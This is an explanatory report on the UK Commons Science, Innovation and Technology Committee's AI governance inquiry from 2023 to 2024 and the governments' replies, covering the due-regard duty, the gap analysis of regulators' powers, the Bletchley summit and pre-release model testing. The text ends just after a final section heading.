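# UK government responses to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's reports on the governance of AI

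## What the committee asked for in August 2023

Between August 2023 and January 2025, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee and two successive UK governments argued publicly over whether the country needed a law on artificial intelligence (AI). The committee is made up of MPs and scrutinises the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy. It published an interim report on 31 August 2023 and a final report on 28 May 2024. A Conservative government responded to the interim report in November 2023, and a Labour government responded to the final report in January 2025.

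In its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged ministers to legislate before the next general election. Ministers had already said that they expected to legislate at some point, so the dispute was about timing.

### The committee and its inquiry

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or Lords appointed by Parliament to investigate a subject. Only backbenchers may sit on one, according to the Institute for Government's *Select committees*, which excludes ministers and others on the government payroll. In the Commons, each department has a committee of up to 11 members that examines its spending, policies and administration. The members choose a topic, invite written evidence, question witnesses and publish a report with recommendations.

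The government does not have to accept those recommendations. It has undertaken to reply within two months "when possible", according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, but it often takes longer. A committee also cannot order a minister to appear before it, so it relies on goodwill and the embarrassment a refusal would cause. In June 2026, an MP complained that the health department's reply to another committee was two months overdue. According to Hansard's *Point of Order* (2026), the Deputy Speaker called the two-month deadline a "long-standing and well-understood convention" and said she had no power to compel a reply. A general election also ends every Commons committee and any inquiry it has not finished.

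In August 2023, six of the committee's 11 members were Conservatives, including the chair, Greg Clark. Four were Labour MPs and one was from the Scottish National Party. A committee with a Conservative majority was therefore pressing Conservative ministers to legislate.

The committee opened its inquiry on 20 October 2022, according to UKAuthority's *Impact of AI on the public sector select committee inquiry launched*. It wanted to know how AI was affecting society and the economy, whether and how the state should regulate it, and how to assess a forthcoming government policy document. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and AI became a much less specialised subject. By the time of the interim report, the committee had received over 100 written submissions and heard from 24 people, including researchers, company executives and campaigners. The MPs used ChatGPT to write the report's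 opening paragraph and said so in the next, adding that the tool was "not yet a perfect substitute for the way things are done now".

### What the government had proposed

The awaited document appeared on 29 March 2023 as a white paper, the form in which a UK government usually sets out policy before it legislates: the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). DSIT built it around five principles for regulators to apply:

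- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and those responsible should keep assessing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand how it reaches decisions, to a degree that fits the risk.
- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
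- Accountability and governance: there should be clear lines of responsibility for each system.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision, though DSIT noted that its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress "at this stage".

Existing regulators were to apply these principles in their own fields. The Information Commissioner's Office, for example, would cover data protection, and the medicines regulator would cover medical devices. DSIT reasoned that risk depends on how AI is used. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop does not need the same rules as a similar one that helps to diagnose patients, and a regulator that knows the field can best judge the risk. DSIT argued that a new AI regulator would bring "complexity and confusion" and would probably clash with the existing ones.

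DSIT acknowledged that some regulators had little capacity or AI expertise and that some risks fell between regulators' remits. It therefore planned central support functions inside government. Officials would monitor whether the framework was working, assess risks across the economy, scan for new developments and regulatory gaps, support trials of new products, inform businesses and the public, and keep the UK's rules compatible with those of other countries.

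The principles would not have the force of law at first. DSIT feared that "rigid and onerous" requirements would hold back innovation and slow the government's response to changes in the technology. But some regulators had told the department that they lacked a legal basis for considering the principles. DSIT therefore expected to introduce a duty to have "due regard" to them, after a trial period and "when parliamentary time allows". A regulator would have to show that it had taken each principle into account, but could still conclude that its sector needed no action. DSIT would not introduce the duty if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it.

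In July 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told the Liaison Committee, which questions prime ministers, that the government could probably do much of the early work, such as testing AI models for safety, without legislation.

### The twelve challenges

The interim report is best known for listing twelve problems that the MPs thought any system of AI governance must deal with.

| Challenge | The problem |
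|---|---|
| 1. Bias | AI can pick up prejudice from data and from its makers, and pass it on. |
| 2. Privacy | Organisations can use AI to identify people and exploit their personal information in ways the public does not want. |
| 3. Misrepresentation | People can use AI to fake someone's words, actions or character. |
| 4. Access to data | The most powerful AI needs very large datasets, and few organisations hold them. |
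| 5. Access to compute | Powerful AI also needs enormous computing power ("compute"), which few organisations can get. |
| 6. Black box | Some AI models cannot explain their results, which makes transparency hard to achieve. |
| 7. Open source | Open code may help transparency and innovation, while secret code may concentrate market power but make harms easier to regulate. |
| 8. Intellectual property and copyright | Some AI models draw on other people's work, so policy must establish the creators' rights and the authorities must enforce them. |
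| 9. Liability | Where someone does harm with an AI tool, policy must establish whether its developer or provider bears any liability. |
| 10. Employment | AI will disrupt jobs, and policymakers have to anticipate and manage the disruption. |
| 11. International coordination | AI is a global technology, so countries need to work out the rules together. |
| 12. Existential risk | Some people see AI as a major threat to human life, and if they could be right, governance must protect national security. |

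The committee did not rank the twelve challenges, and it conceded that the best responses to them were not yet obvious. It proposed its own responses only in the final report. At this stage it offered evidence that the problems were real and that informed people disagreed about them.

Facial recognition by the police is the most detailed case. Lindsey Chiswick, the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence, told the MPs that the force had deployed it six times in 2023, with four correct alerts, no false alerts and two arrests. Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory, which had tested the software, explained that the results depended on the match threshold, which is how alike two faces must be before the system reports a match. The police chose this threshold themselves. At low thresholds the software began to show a bias against black people, though Mansfield believed that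 the police had not been using those settings. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, disputed his account of the settings. It pointed to a significant gap in false matches between black and other subjects at thresholds below 0.6, and wrote that the force had gone as low as 0.55 in 2017 and 2018. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the committee that without a comprehensive regulatory framework nobody could guarantee that such systems would be reasonably accurate.

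On the black box problem, the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt called the assumption that future AI would be inexplicable "a counsel of despair" and thought society should demand better. A group of medical researchers in Birmingham disagreed, at least for their own field. They wrote that much of medicine is already fairly opaque, and that a demonstrably safe and effective tool should not have to be explainable as well.

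The existential challenge divided opinion most. Ian Hogarth, an investor whom the government had just put in charge of its AI taskforce, had written that "God-like AI" might make the human race obsolete or destroy it. Joelle Pineau, who helped to lead AI research at Meta, thought that focusing on such outcomes crowded out rational discussion of any others. DSIT had rated the existential risks "high impact but low probability" in the white paper. The MPs did not choose between these views.

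The committee's list went well beyond the white paper and included three issues that DSIT had expressly left outside its framework: access to data (challenge 4), access to compute (challenge 5), and the balance between content producers and AI developers (challenge 8). Other parts of government were already working on some of these. Ministers had announced new supercomputing facilities, and the Intellectual Property Office was drafting a voluntary code on copyright. A full response to the committee would have to cover this work too, and an AI bill of the kind DSIT had in mind would settle only some of the challenges.

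### The recommendations

The committee asked the government to address each of the twelve challenges, at home and through diplomacy, and to set out how it would do so. It also wanted a gap analysis of the regulators' money and staff, and of whether any of them needed new legal powers to enforce the principles. This went little further than existing plans, because DSIT had already undertaken to assess within six months whether the main regulators could apply the principles, and had named insufficient powers as one possible obstacle.

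The committee's most important recommendation concerned legislation. The MPs argued that because the government had said it might create a due-regard duty, there should be "a tightly-focussed AI Bill in the new session of Parliament". They asked ministers to confirm whether such a law was coming and to say what work officials had done on its possible contents. This request referred to legislation in "the next Parliament", which strictly means the one after the election. The rest of the argument leaves little doubt that the committee meant the session about to begin, a period of about a year within a Parliament.

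The committee also welcomed the Foundation Model Taskforce and asked for details of its full membership, terms of reference and first pilot projects. The government had set up the taskforce under Hogarth, with an initial £100 million, to research the safety of the large general-purpose models behind tools such as ChatGPT and to try out AI in public services. For the international AI safety summit that Sunak planned to host that autumn, the committee proposed using the twelve challenges as the basis for discussion and inviting "as wide a range of countries as possible". Alongside the summit, it wanted a separate forum for liberal democracies to protect one another against states and others hostile to their values.

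The MPs accepted the sector-by-sector approach as "a sensible starting point", because new regulators take time to set up, though they suspected that the twelve challenges might need stronger coordination from central government. They did not back the calls, widespread that year, for a pause in developing some kinds of AI, and they doubted that anyone could bring one about. They also observed that companies with a comfortable lead sometimes favour regulation because it keeps newcomers out. They urged the government "to accelerate, not to pause" its work on the rules for AI.

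### Why the committee wanted a law so soon

The committee wanted the government to legislate quickly, partly because of the parliamentary calendar. A new session was due to open in November 2023 with the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's planned bills. It would be the last session before a general election, which most people expected in 2024. The committee estimated that if the speech included no AI bill, the UK would probably have no new AI law until late 2025, nearly three years after the white paper.

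The European Union, meanwhile, was negotiating its AI Act, which would sort AI systems by risk, ban some uses and place obligations on the companies that make or deploy the rest. The MPs feared that the Act would become the standard everywhere and "be hard to displace", even if Britain could have come up with something better. In the committee's press release, *AI offers significant opportunities but twelve governance challenges must be addressed*, they cited the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as an approach that had taken hold and that others had then found difficult to depart from. They also had in mind social media, which had grown for 20 years before governments took serious steps against its harms. The UK's Online Safety Bill was still going through Parliament that summer.

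The committee's point about the calendar is hard to fault, but its inference that ministers should therefore bring in a bill is weaker. It treated the due-regard duty as a "commitment", although DSIT had made it conditional on a trial that had barely started. If ministers had legislated in November, they would have done so without the evidence they had said they would wait for. It is also not obvious how such a duty could have competed with the EU's AI Act. It would have bound British regulators, not companies, and left each regulator free to do nothing, so a foreign government looking for a model would have found little to copy. The bill would have needed more in it to rival the Act, but the committee described those additions only as "any further requirements that may emerge".

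Clark nevertheless told reporters that ministers needed to "get on with it", according to PoliticsHome. The BBC's *Pass AI law soon or risk falling behind, MPs warn* reports that the government was willing to consider further steps if necessary, but that a spokesperson pointed to the summit and the taskforce's £100 million without saying whether ministers agreed about a bill. By convention, ministers had until the end of October to reply in full, a week before the King's Speech on 7 November.

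## The November 2023 reply: why ministers would not legislate yet

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's reply on 16 November 2023, sixteen days after the conventional deadline. In the meantime, ministers hosted their AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and the King's Speech on 7 November contained no AI bill. The speech therefore showed the MPs that ministers had not followed their main recommendation, nine days before the committee could publish the government's reasons.

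On the day of the speech, Greg Clark, the committee's chair, said he was disappointed and warned that the UK risked falling behind other countries, as Landi reported in *Lack of AI Bill disappointing, says technology committee chairman* (2023). On 9 November Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, told the Commons that the government would "absolutely" bring forward an AI law in future but would not be rushed into it. The Inverness Courier's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary* also reports that Labour's Matt Rodda complained that the speech included a bill on London's pedicabs but not one on AI.

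### What ministers accepted and what they refused

The interim report made nine recommendations, according to *Governance of AI Report*, a summary of the reply by the law firm Wiggin. Ministers said they agreed with the twelve challenges and listed what they were already doing about them. The table compares the committee's main requests with the government's answers, some of which it had given at the summit, before the reply.

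| What the committee asked for | What the government answered or had done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Address all twelve challenges | Agreed with them and listed existing work | Accepted in principle |
| An AI bill in the new session | No immediate legislation | Refused for now |
| A gap analysis of regulators' powers, staff and money | Promised an updated assessment of the regulatory framework in its response to the white paper consultation | Deferred |
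| Stronger central coordination, if needed | A new unit in DSIT to monitor AI risks | Partly accepted |
| Details of the taskforce | Confirmed its members and terms of reference | Accepted, at least on those points |
| A wide range of countries at the summit | 28 countries attended, including China | Accepted |
| The twelve challenges as the basis for the summit | An agenda centred on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models | Largely set aside |
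| A separate forum for liberal democracies | A closed session for the G7 and a few other partners | Partly met |

Ministers addressed the bill on page 8 of the reply, writing that "rather than rushing to legislate" they wanted to learn what AI models could do and what risks they posed, while considering how to act. The passage appears in the inquiry's final report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024).

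The government's decision to defer the gap analysis mattered almost as much as its refusal to introduce a bill, because the analysis was the obvious way to find out whether the country needed one. Ministers promised to respond to the white paper consultation by the end of 2023 but did not publish the response until February 2024. The committee's final report cites that response, rather than the November reply, for the government's commitment to review gaps in regulators' powers.

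The *AI Governance Update* from Bristows, another law firm, described much of the reply as repeating earlier statements by various departments and public bodies.

### New bodies without new powers

The reply said that DSIT was setting up a Central AI Risk Function to monitor existing and emerging risks, and planned to work with other departments on coordinating the response. This was part of the central support promised in the white paper. The reply also cited an AI and Digital Hub, an advice service for innovators whose questions cut across several regulators' remits. Its host was the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators work together. The risk function and the hub could help regulators notice a problem or agree on who should handle it, but neither gave a regulator any new legal power.

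The largest of these projects was the AI Safety Institute. The Foundation Model Taskforce, which the committee had welcomed in August, became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and on 26 October Rishi Sunak announced that it would become a permanent body. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a Lords committee, wrote that its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances". She wrote that companies tested their own models to no common standard, and that only governments could run tests that depended on secret national security knowledge. Governments also needed to understand the technology better before they could regulate it well.

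The taskforce's £100 million covered that financial year and the next, and ministers promised to fund the institute at the same level until the end of the decade. The institute recruited from universities such as Oxford and Harvard and from companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Donelan said it was "not a regulator" and would not determine government regulation. It also declined to certify any system as safe or to take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

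### The case for waiting

On 8 November, the day after the King's Speech, Matt Clifford and Emran Mian gave the fullest defence of the government's position in evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Clifford, a technology investor, had been the prime minister's representative for the summit, and Mian was the senior DSIT official for digital technologies.

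Clifford's main point was that nobody knew what the next models would be able to do. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. He expected the 2024 models to have received 10 to 100 times that investment. Higher spending tended to produce more capable models, but even the developers could not predict what a particular model could do. Anyone drafting a detailed law in November 2023 would therefore have had to guess at the dangers.

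He also worried about small companies. Only a handful of firms could afford to build such models, so he wanted scrutiny to fall on them rather than on small businesses that used their products. He thought the EU's AI Act and a new US executive order could be criticised for trying to anticipate every possible problem, even in two-person firms.

Mian relied on the existing regulators for AI already in use. The Information Commissioner had taken at least two significant enforcement actions over AI and data protection, and the Competition and Markets Authority had published an initial report on the large general-purpose models. Mian said that DSIT had not seen evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. Clifford added that, outside the frontier, AI mostly changes the scale of existing problems. For example, someone could already doctor a photograph of Greg Clark to put off his voters,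 and AI would make that easier and more common. On this view, regulators needed more skilled people, which legislation alone would not provide.

Parliament had also passed the Online Safety Act only a couple of weeks earlier and was considering bills on digital markets and data protection. Mian wanted to see how far these went before adding to them, though he called the judgement "really finely balanced". At least one committee member, the Conservative Stephen Metcalfe, had some sympathy. He recalled a senior academic at MIT telling the MPs that nearly all the necessary regulation already existed.

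This is a good case against writing detailed rules for frontier developers in 2023, but a much weaker one against the bill the committee had requested, which would have made regulators take account of five broad principles. DSIT had chosen principles so that the framework could still work as the technology changed, and ministers could ask a regulator to consider fairness without knowing how capable GPT-4's successors would be. They did need to know whether the regulators' powers were adequate, but they could learn little about that by testing models.

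Clark pressed Mian on this, asking which regulator would stop deepfakes, which are convincing AI-made fakes of real people, from disrupting an election. Mian named the Electoral Commission but could not say whether it had the powers, and said DSIT was considering the question for its response to the white paper consultation. He was more confident about the Information Commissioner, who in the department's view needed no new powers. Clark asked to see the assessment behind that view, and Mian agreed after some hesitation.

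Two regulators were gaining powers through the legislation Mian had mentioned, and Clark thought it would be extraordinary if none of the others needed any adjustment. He accepted that they might have enough power already, but said it was "worth checking that rather than assuming it". The Ada Lovelace Institute's own gap analysis, from July 2023, provided some evidence for his view. According to Computer Weekly, it found that "large swathes" of the economy were unregulated or only partly regulated.

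Clark wrote to Donelan about the governance of AI on 10 November, two days after the hearing, and she replied on 24 November. UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* records that the committee published his letter two hours after the government's reply to the interim report, and published hers on 6 December.

The parliamentary calendar, which had worried the committee in August, also made waiting risky, but ministers said little about this. Mian acknowledged that the review of regulators' powers was unfinished and told the committee that there were no current plans for legislation. If the review had found a gap in those powers the following spring, ministers would probably have had no bill they could use to close it until after the election.

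### What the Bletchley summit produced

The reply relied heavily on the summit. Ministers said they wanted an evidence-based approach to legislation and, according to Wiggin, named the summit, the taskforce, the institute and their work with the leading companies as sources of that evidence. They also cited a government paper on safety practices for frontier developers.

The summit's best-known product was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed. Clifford described it to the committee as the first shared statement of what frontier AI is, what risks it carries and how countries might work together on them. The United States and China both signed, which Clark called "a considerable achievement" in the Commons (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). The declaration is not a treaty and creates no formal obligations.

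The 28 countries also agreed to produce a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would chair a panel of experts nominated by the countries. Following the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the report would synthesise existing research for governments. It would not make recommendations. Korea agreed to host the next summit in about six months, and France agreed to host another after roughly a year. The organisers hoped to have the report ready for the summit in Korea.

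The agreement with the most immediate practical significance came from a smaller meeting on the second day. Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to let governments help test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. The governments were those of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. China did not take part. Clifford said the organisers had always meant to restrict the session to countries with shared values and a history of security cooperation. This made it similar to the forum of liberal democracies the committee had proposed.

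OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before its release, doing most of the work itself. Clifford thought this responsible but doubted that a company with close competitors would wait so long again. Government testers would use a model in the form the public would get, testing a chatbot by chatting with it, and were not asking for its underlying code and numerical settings. The agreement was voluntary. Clifford said the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", and by the following spring there was a dispute about whether they were honouring it.

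Before the summit, seven developers had also published safety policies that outsiders could hold them to. Clark told PoliticsHome that the government would have to act if testers found something dangerous, but that "the mechanism for acting has not been determined".

In mid-November 2023, the summit had mainly produced a plan for collecting evidence. The scientific report was about six months away, and the models that the companies had promised to submit did not yet exist. Ministers could fairly cite this as a reason to wait before regulating frontier developers, but it had almost no bearing on whether the Electoral Commission or the medicines regulator could do its job.

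### The challenges it left to other measures

The summit dealt most directly with two of the committee's twelve challenges, international coordination and existential risk, and touched on several others. Clifford said countries still had big unanswered questions on subjects including open source and the small number of companies able to afford the most powerful models. The reply addressed employment through education, with more emphasis on digital skills in schools and more opportunities for adults to retrain. As the summit closed, Clark called in the committee's *Bletchley Park AI Summit* for governments to treat near-term problems with the same urgency and unity as frontier risks.

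Ministers wrote that many of the challenges, including bias, copyright and liability, involved risks that foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products run) or frontier AI either created or made worse. That is true but incomplete, and it made a programme centred on those models look like a broader answer than it was.

At the summit, the institute's researchers demonstrated bias in a model, which gave less ambitious advice when the wording suggested that the person asking was working class. In her letter, Donelan also mentioned that the institute might develop techniques for finding bias in training data. But the committee's most detailed example of bias had been police facial recognition, which is a specialised tool. Testing the models behind chatbots would not reveal whether officers had set a facial recognition system's match threshold badly.

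The government also had a voluntary standard under which public bodies publish details of the algorithms they use. Clark told Mian that it had produced only six reports in over a year. He contrasted it with draft US guidance that would require federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers and report on sensitive uses such as predicting who will reoffend. Mian agreed that DSIT had more to do on transparency but denied that Britain was behind.

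The government handled copyright separately. Besides the voluntary code already being drafted, it had promised specific legislation if AI companies and the creative industries could not agree, according to Computer Weekly. Ministers had not yet said what would lead them to legislate on AI in general. None of the summit's agreements addressed whether developers had to pay authors.

Mian illustrated the liability problem to the committee with the example of a small business that builds a service on a large company's model without knowing what data went into it or what biases it has. He said liability could then "end up in the wrong place". Firms usually deal with this through contracts, but a small customer has little bargaining power against a very large supplier. DSIT was still looking at the problem.

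Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative member, objected that a right to sue the supplier would not stop the service from producing racist material. Mian answered that public testing of the underlying model would give small businesses enough confidence that they would not have to repeat the work for every contract. The arrangements ministers had just announced could not justify that much confidence. The companies had agreed to government testing for the most extreme risks, such as help with a biological attack, and the institute had said it would not declare any system safe. A small business would still have had to check for itself whether the model was fit for its customers.

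## How the committee tested and judged the government's case

On 13 December 2023, five weeks after the committee heard from the officials, the minister, Michelle Donelan, appeared before it with Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior civil servant. Greg Clark began by asking whether to expect an AI bill during the parliamentary session, and Donelan answered "No", according to the committee's transcript.

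### The one-clause bill

Donelan agreed that every country would eventually have to legislate on AI, but she objected that legislation would take too long. A British law takes about a year to pass on average, and she expected the next generation of models within six months. Ministers had therefore concentrated on what they could do at once, mainly the testing agreement and the AI Safety Institute. She said people in Brussels had told her the EU's new AI Office would not be fully functional for two to three years, whereas the institute could already evaluate models.

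This was a reason not to rely on a new law for the models of mid-2024, but it didn't justify putting off the due-regard duty, which Clark raised next. He asked how "a one-clause Bill" requiring regulators to have due regard to the white paper's principles would stifle innovation. Donelan replied that regulators had to obey the law anyway and that the principles were meant to make their work more consistent. When Clark asked again what the problem would be, she said the duty was only one of the things people might want in an AI law. He pointed out that it was the one the government had said it would need. She accepted this, but thought it would be "very peculiar" to pass a bill on that alone.

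Donelan never explained how the duty would stifle innovation. Her last answer was the best, because a government that expects to need a larger AI law has some reason to do everything in one bill. But she also told Clark that ministers had not settled the contents or timing of that bill, so nobody could estimate how long regulators would go without the duty. She noted that the white paper had not promised the duty within that Parliament. Clark reminded her that the wording was "when parliamentary time allows". Since the government controls most of the Commons timetable, it could largely decide when that was.

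Committee members disagreed about whether the King's Speech should have included an AI bill. Stephen Metcalfe, who co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI, told Donelan that ministers had been right to leave one out. People kept calling for legislation, he said, but could not tell the committee what to put in it. That was a fair criticism of the committee's own interim report, which had left most of the bill's contents open, although the due-regard duty was one specific proposal. When Metcalfe asked whether Britain might sort AI tools by risk, as the EU was doing, Donelan called that approach "quite a blunt tool".

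### The dispute over the gap analysis

Graham Stringer, a Labour member, asked whether DSIT had begun the gap analysis of regulators' powers that the committee had recommended in August. Donelan said this was a core part of the new central risk function's work. When Clark asked whether she would publish it, she conceded, "We have not done it as formally as you are identifying". She doubted the value of a single exercise because AI was changing so fast that the results might be out of date within months.

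Munby said that officials were nevertheless going through all the regulators systematically, asking about their capabilities and powers. Clark compared the situation to the pandemic. Nobody knew where a threat from AI would come from, so he thought the government should prepare systematically. He asked whether it could share the analysis and keep it updated. Munby said only that it might be appropriate to share more at some point.

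She gave a better reason than Donelan's for why the government had no list of missing powers. Some regulators had at first thought they needed new powers but, after building up their expertise, decided they did not. Most already had powers over outcomes, which still apply when AI produces the outcome. Data protection law, for example, already contains obligations on fairness and non-discrimination, and organisations needed guidance from the Information Commissioner on how to meet them. She said that if officials had found three definite gaps, the government would act on them.

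This is plausible, but the MPs had no way to check it. The speed of change in AI justifies updating a published analysis, but not withholding one. Donelan also relied on the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which had just received £2 million from the government. Clark pointed out that the forum's members had selected themselves and that AI affects many regulators outside it.

### The fuller case of February 2024

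On 6 February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its response to the white paper consultation, which had drawn 409 written submissions. DSIT kept the sector-by-sector approach and the five principles, which remained without legal force. It argued that a non-statutory approach "currently offers critical adaptability" while the government was establishing the system. DSIT still expected to introduce the due-regard duty after reviewing how regulators managed without it.

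The consultation gave this argument only partial support. Most of those who answered DSIT's question agreed that the duty would strengthen regulators' mandates "while retaining a flexible approach to implementation". But some respondents wanted a trial period first, because they feared that a rushed duty would disrupt regulation and innovation, and nearly a quarter warned that regulators would need more resources to carry it out.

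DSIT acknowledged that the most capable general-purpose models did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that build them. In its fictional example, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built the tool on a foreign company's model trained on biased employment records. The tool rejects a well-suited applicant, who brings a discrimination claim. The accountancy firm would usually be legally liable, even though the companies further up the supply chain were better placed to prevent the bias.

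The department therefore made a case for future binding rules on the few companies developing such models. It would want to be satisfied on all of these points before legislating:

- Existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and ministers had identified targeted measures that would reduce the risks.
- Ministers were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
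- Existing legal powers could not deal with the risks effectively.
- The new rules would significantly reduce risk without unduly holding back innovation and competition.

The rules might apply to models above a threshold, which DSIT thought it could base on the computing power used in training and on tests of risky capabilities. Possible obligations included being open about training data and managing risks within the company.

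Ministers had not previously given such conditions for an AI law. The conditions were loose and included no figures, and ministers themselves would judge whether they had been met. DSIT had arguably gone some way towards meeting the third in the same document, by acknowledging that existing law might not cover the risks. The second depended on whether companies were keeping their promises, and the public knew little about that.

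DSIT promised to review potential gaps in regulators' powers and remits, but gave no date for publishing the results. It also promised to set up a steering committee of officials and key regulators by spring. It asked 14 regulators to explain by 30 April how they were dealing with AI, including whether they had the necessary skills, and announced £10 million to help them develop expertise and tools. The law firm Osborne Clarke welcomed the review in *Artificial intelligence*, noting that a gap analysis had been "notably missing". DSIT also made its algorithmic transparency standard compulsory for government departments, after Clark had complained in November that the voluntary version had produced so few reports.

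Clark's reaction was much warmer than the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's response to the King's Speech three months earlier, *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023). In his committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*, he said he was pleased that the analysis would take place and that the government was right to keep legislation "under review". He went further in an interview for PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks*, saying he would want faster legislation if companies were not complying with regulators or if a gap in powers emerged, but criticising the EU for legislating before it knew exactly what it needed.

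Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute took the opposite view in the same article. He thought that "only hard rules" could give developers a reason to comply and regulators the power to act. Like Donelan, he pointed out that an AI law would take a year or more to pass, but he concluded that the government should therefore start at once. His argument was stronger, because the longer ministers waited, the more new models would reach the public before any law was in force.

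### The final report's verdict

The committee agreed its final report on 23 May 2024, the day after Rishi Sunak called a general election, and published it on 28 May. It addressed the recommendations to whoever won. In its press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee called the sectoral approach "right". In the report, it wrote that the next government should "stand ready" to introduce an AI law if existing legislation, the regulators' work and the companies' voluntary commitments proved insufficient.

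The MPs also tried to make the government's conditions for legislating easier to check. They asked ministers to give more detail on what would trigger a decision, including any measures of a model's performance or of the computing power used to train it. Ministers would report to Parliament every quarter on whether developments had met those criteria. This was a good remedy for the vagueness of the technical conditions set out in February, but the committee did not suggest how to measure ministers' confidence in the companies, or the point at which a rule unduly holds back innovation.

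The committee welcomed the government's promise on the gap analysis but observed that there was "no longer time" to change any regulator's powers before the election. It had warned of much the same problem in August 2023. It asked the next government to publish the results as soon as it could and to legislate promptly to address any gaps. There was still little evidence on whether gaps existed. The regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications had all told the committee that they were well placed to respond to AI in their sectors. Melanie Dawes, the chief executive of Ofcom, the communications regulator, still wanted the government to look for gaps.

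The committee also wanted the new steering committee to be able to direct regulators whose remits overlapped while respecting their independence, but did not explain how the government could do both.

The committee's sharpest criticism was that the £10 million was "clearly insufficient". Split equally, it would give each of the 14 regulators about £714,000. The committee put this at roughly 0.0085% of Microsoft's UK turnover in the year to June 2023, which implies a turnover of about £8.4 billion.

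The comparison shows how much richer the companies are than the bodies that oversee them, but it is little help in judging what a regulator needs. Microsoft's turnover includes everything it sells in Britain, and DSIT had not proposed to split the money equally. Dawes gave the committee more useful evidence when she said Ofcom would need new resources if the government asked it to do more on AI. The Treasury had held Ofcom's spending cap flat in cash terms for many years. The £10 million was also a tenth of what ministers had initially given the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. The MPs asked the next government for more money and suggested a levy on industry. The Financial Conduct Authority offered a precedent, as it already runs entirely on fees from the firms it regulates.

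### Access to unreleased models

In December Donelan told the committee that the institute had tested some existing models, but that the next generation was not ready to evaluate. By April 2024 Clark understood that several new models were about to be released. He asked her in the Commons whether the institute had had access to them, as the companies had agreed at Bletchley Park, and whether developers had made the changes it requested. Donelan replied that the institute was the first in the world to test models before and after release, but would not give specifics (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024).

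Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed testing before release, for its Gemini model. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet given access to their unreleased models. In May the institute published the results of its tests on five models, all already available to the public.

The MPs were careful to say that they did not know whether the report was accurate. If it was, they wrote, it would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust in AI. They asked the government to disclose:

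- which models the institute had tested before release, how it had tested them and what it had found;
- whether developers had made changes as a result, or had declined to;
- which models the institute had been unable to get access to, and why;
- the names of any developers that had refused access, with their justification.

The agreement was voluntary, so publicity was about the only pressure available. One argument against publicity is that a company might hesitate to hand over a model if the government was going to publish the faults it found. But ministers had said they would consider legislating if they lost confidence in voluntary measures. Without at least a list of the models tested, nobody outside government could judge whether that confidence was justified.

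### Three challenges with new answers

The committee offered solutions to all twelve of its challenges, describing these solutions as a "starter for ten". Several built on what it had written in 2023. In three cases, it changed its view of the problem.

On the black box problem, the MPs now accepted that some models would remain unexplainable and told regulators to prioritise testing what the models produce. This was close to the view of the Birmingham medical researchers and far from that of Nigel Shadbolt, who had wanted society to demand explanations. Clark reasoned that biases might not be detectable in how a model was built, so testers should look for unacceptable consequences.

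The National Physical Laboratory found bias in police facial recognition software by running it at different match thresholds, which did not require an explanation of each match. But such tests only cover the settings that somebody tries, and a rejected job applicant cannot learn from a good average result what went wrong in her case. The committee partly dealt with this by recommending that trained people always review AI decisions in areas such as recruitment and insurance, and that those affected have a right to challenge them.

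On open source, the interim report had weighed the risk of concentrated market power against the ease of regulating harms. The committee now focused on whether the market was diverse and competitive enough to support both open and proprietary models, which addresses the concentration of power but not the harms. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, had told the MPs that people were generating child sexual abuse images with AI tools, most of them open-source. It wanted more oversight of open models before release. The committee instead asked how the government would ensure that police and regulators had the resources to respond.

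The third change was on international coordination. In 2023 the committee had written that the development of rules for AI "must be an international undertaking". It still wanted summits where countries could discuss risks and share good practice, but it was now unconvinced that a global system of AI governance was realistic or desirable. It thought differences between countries were inevitable and might reflect healthy economic competition.

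### A softer call for a law

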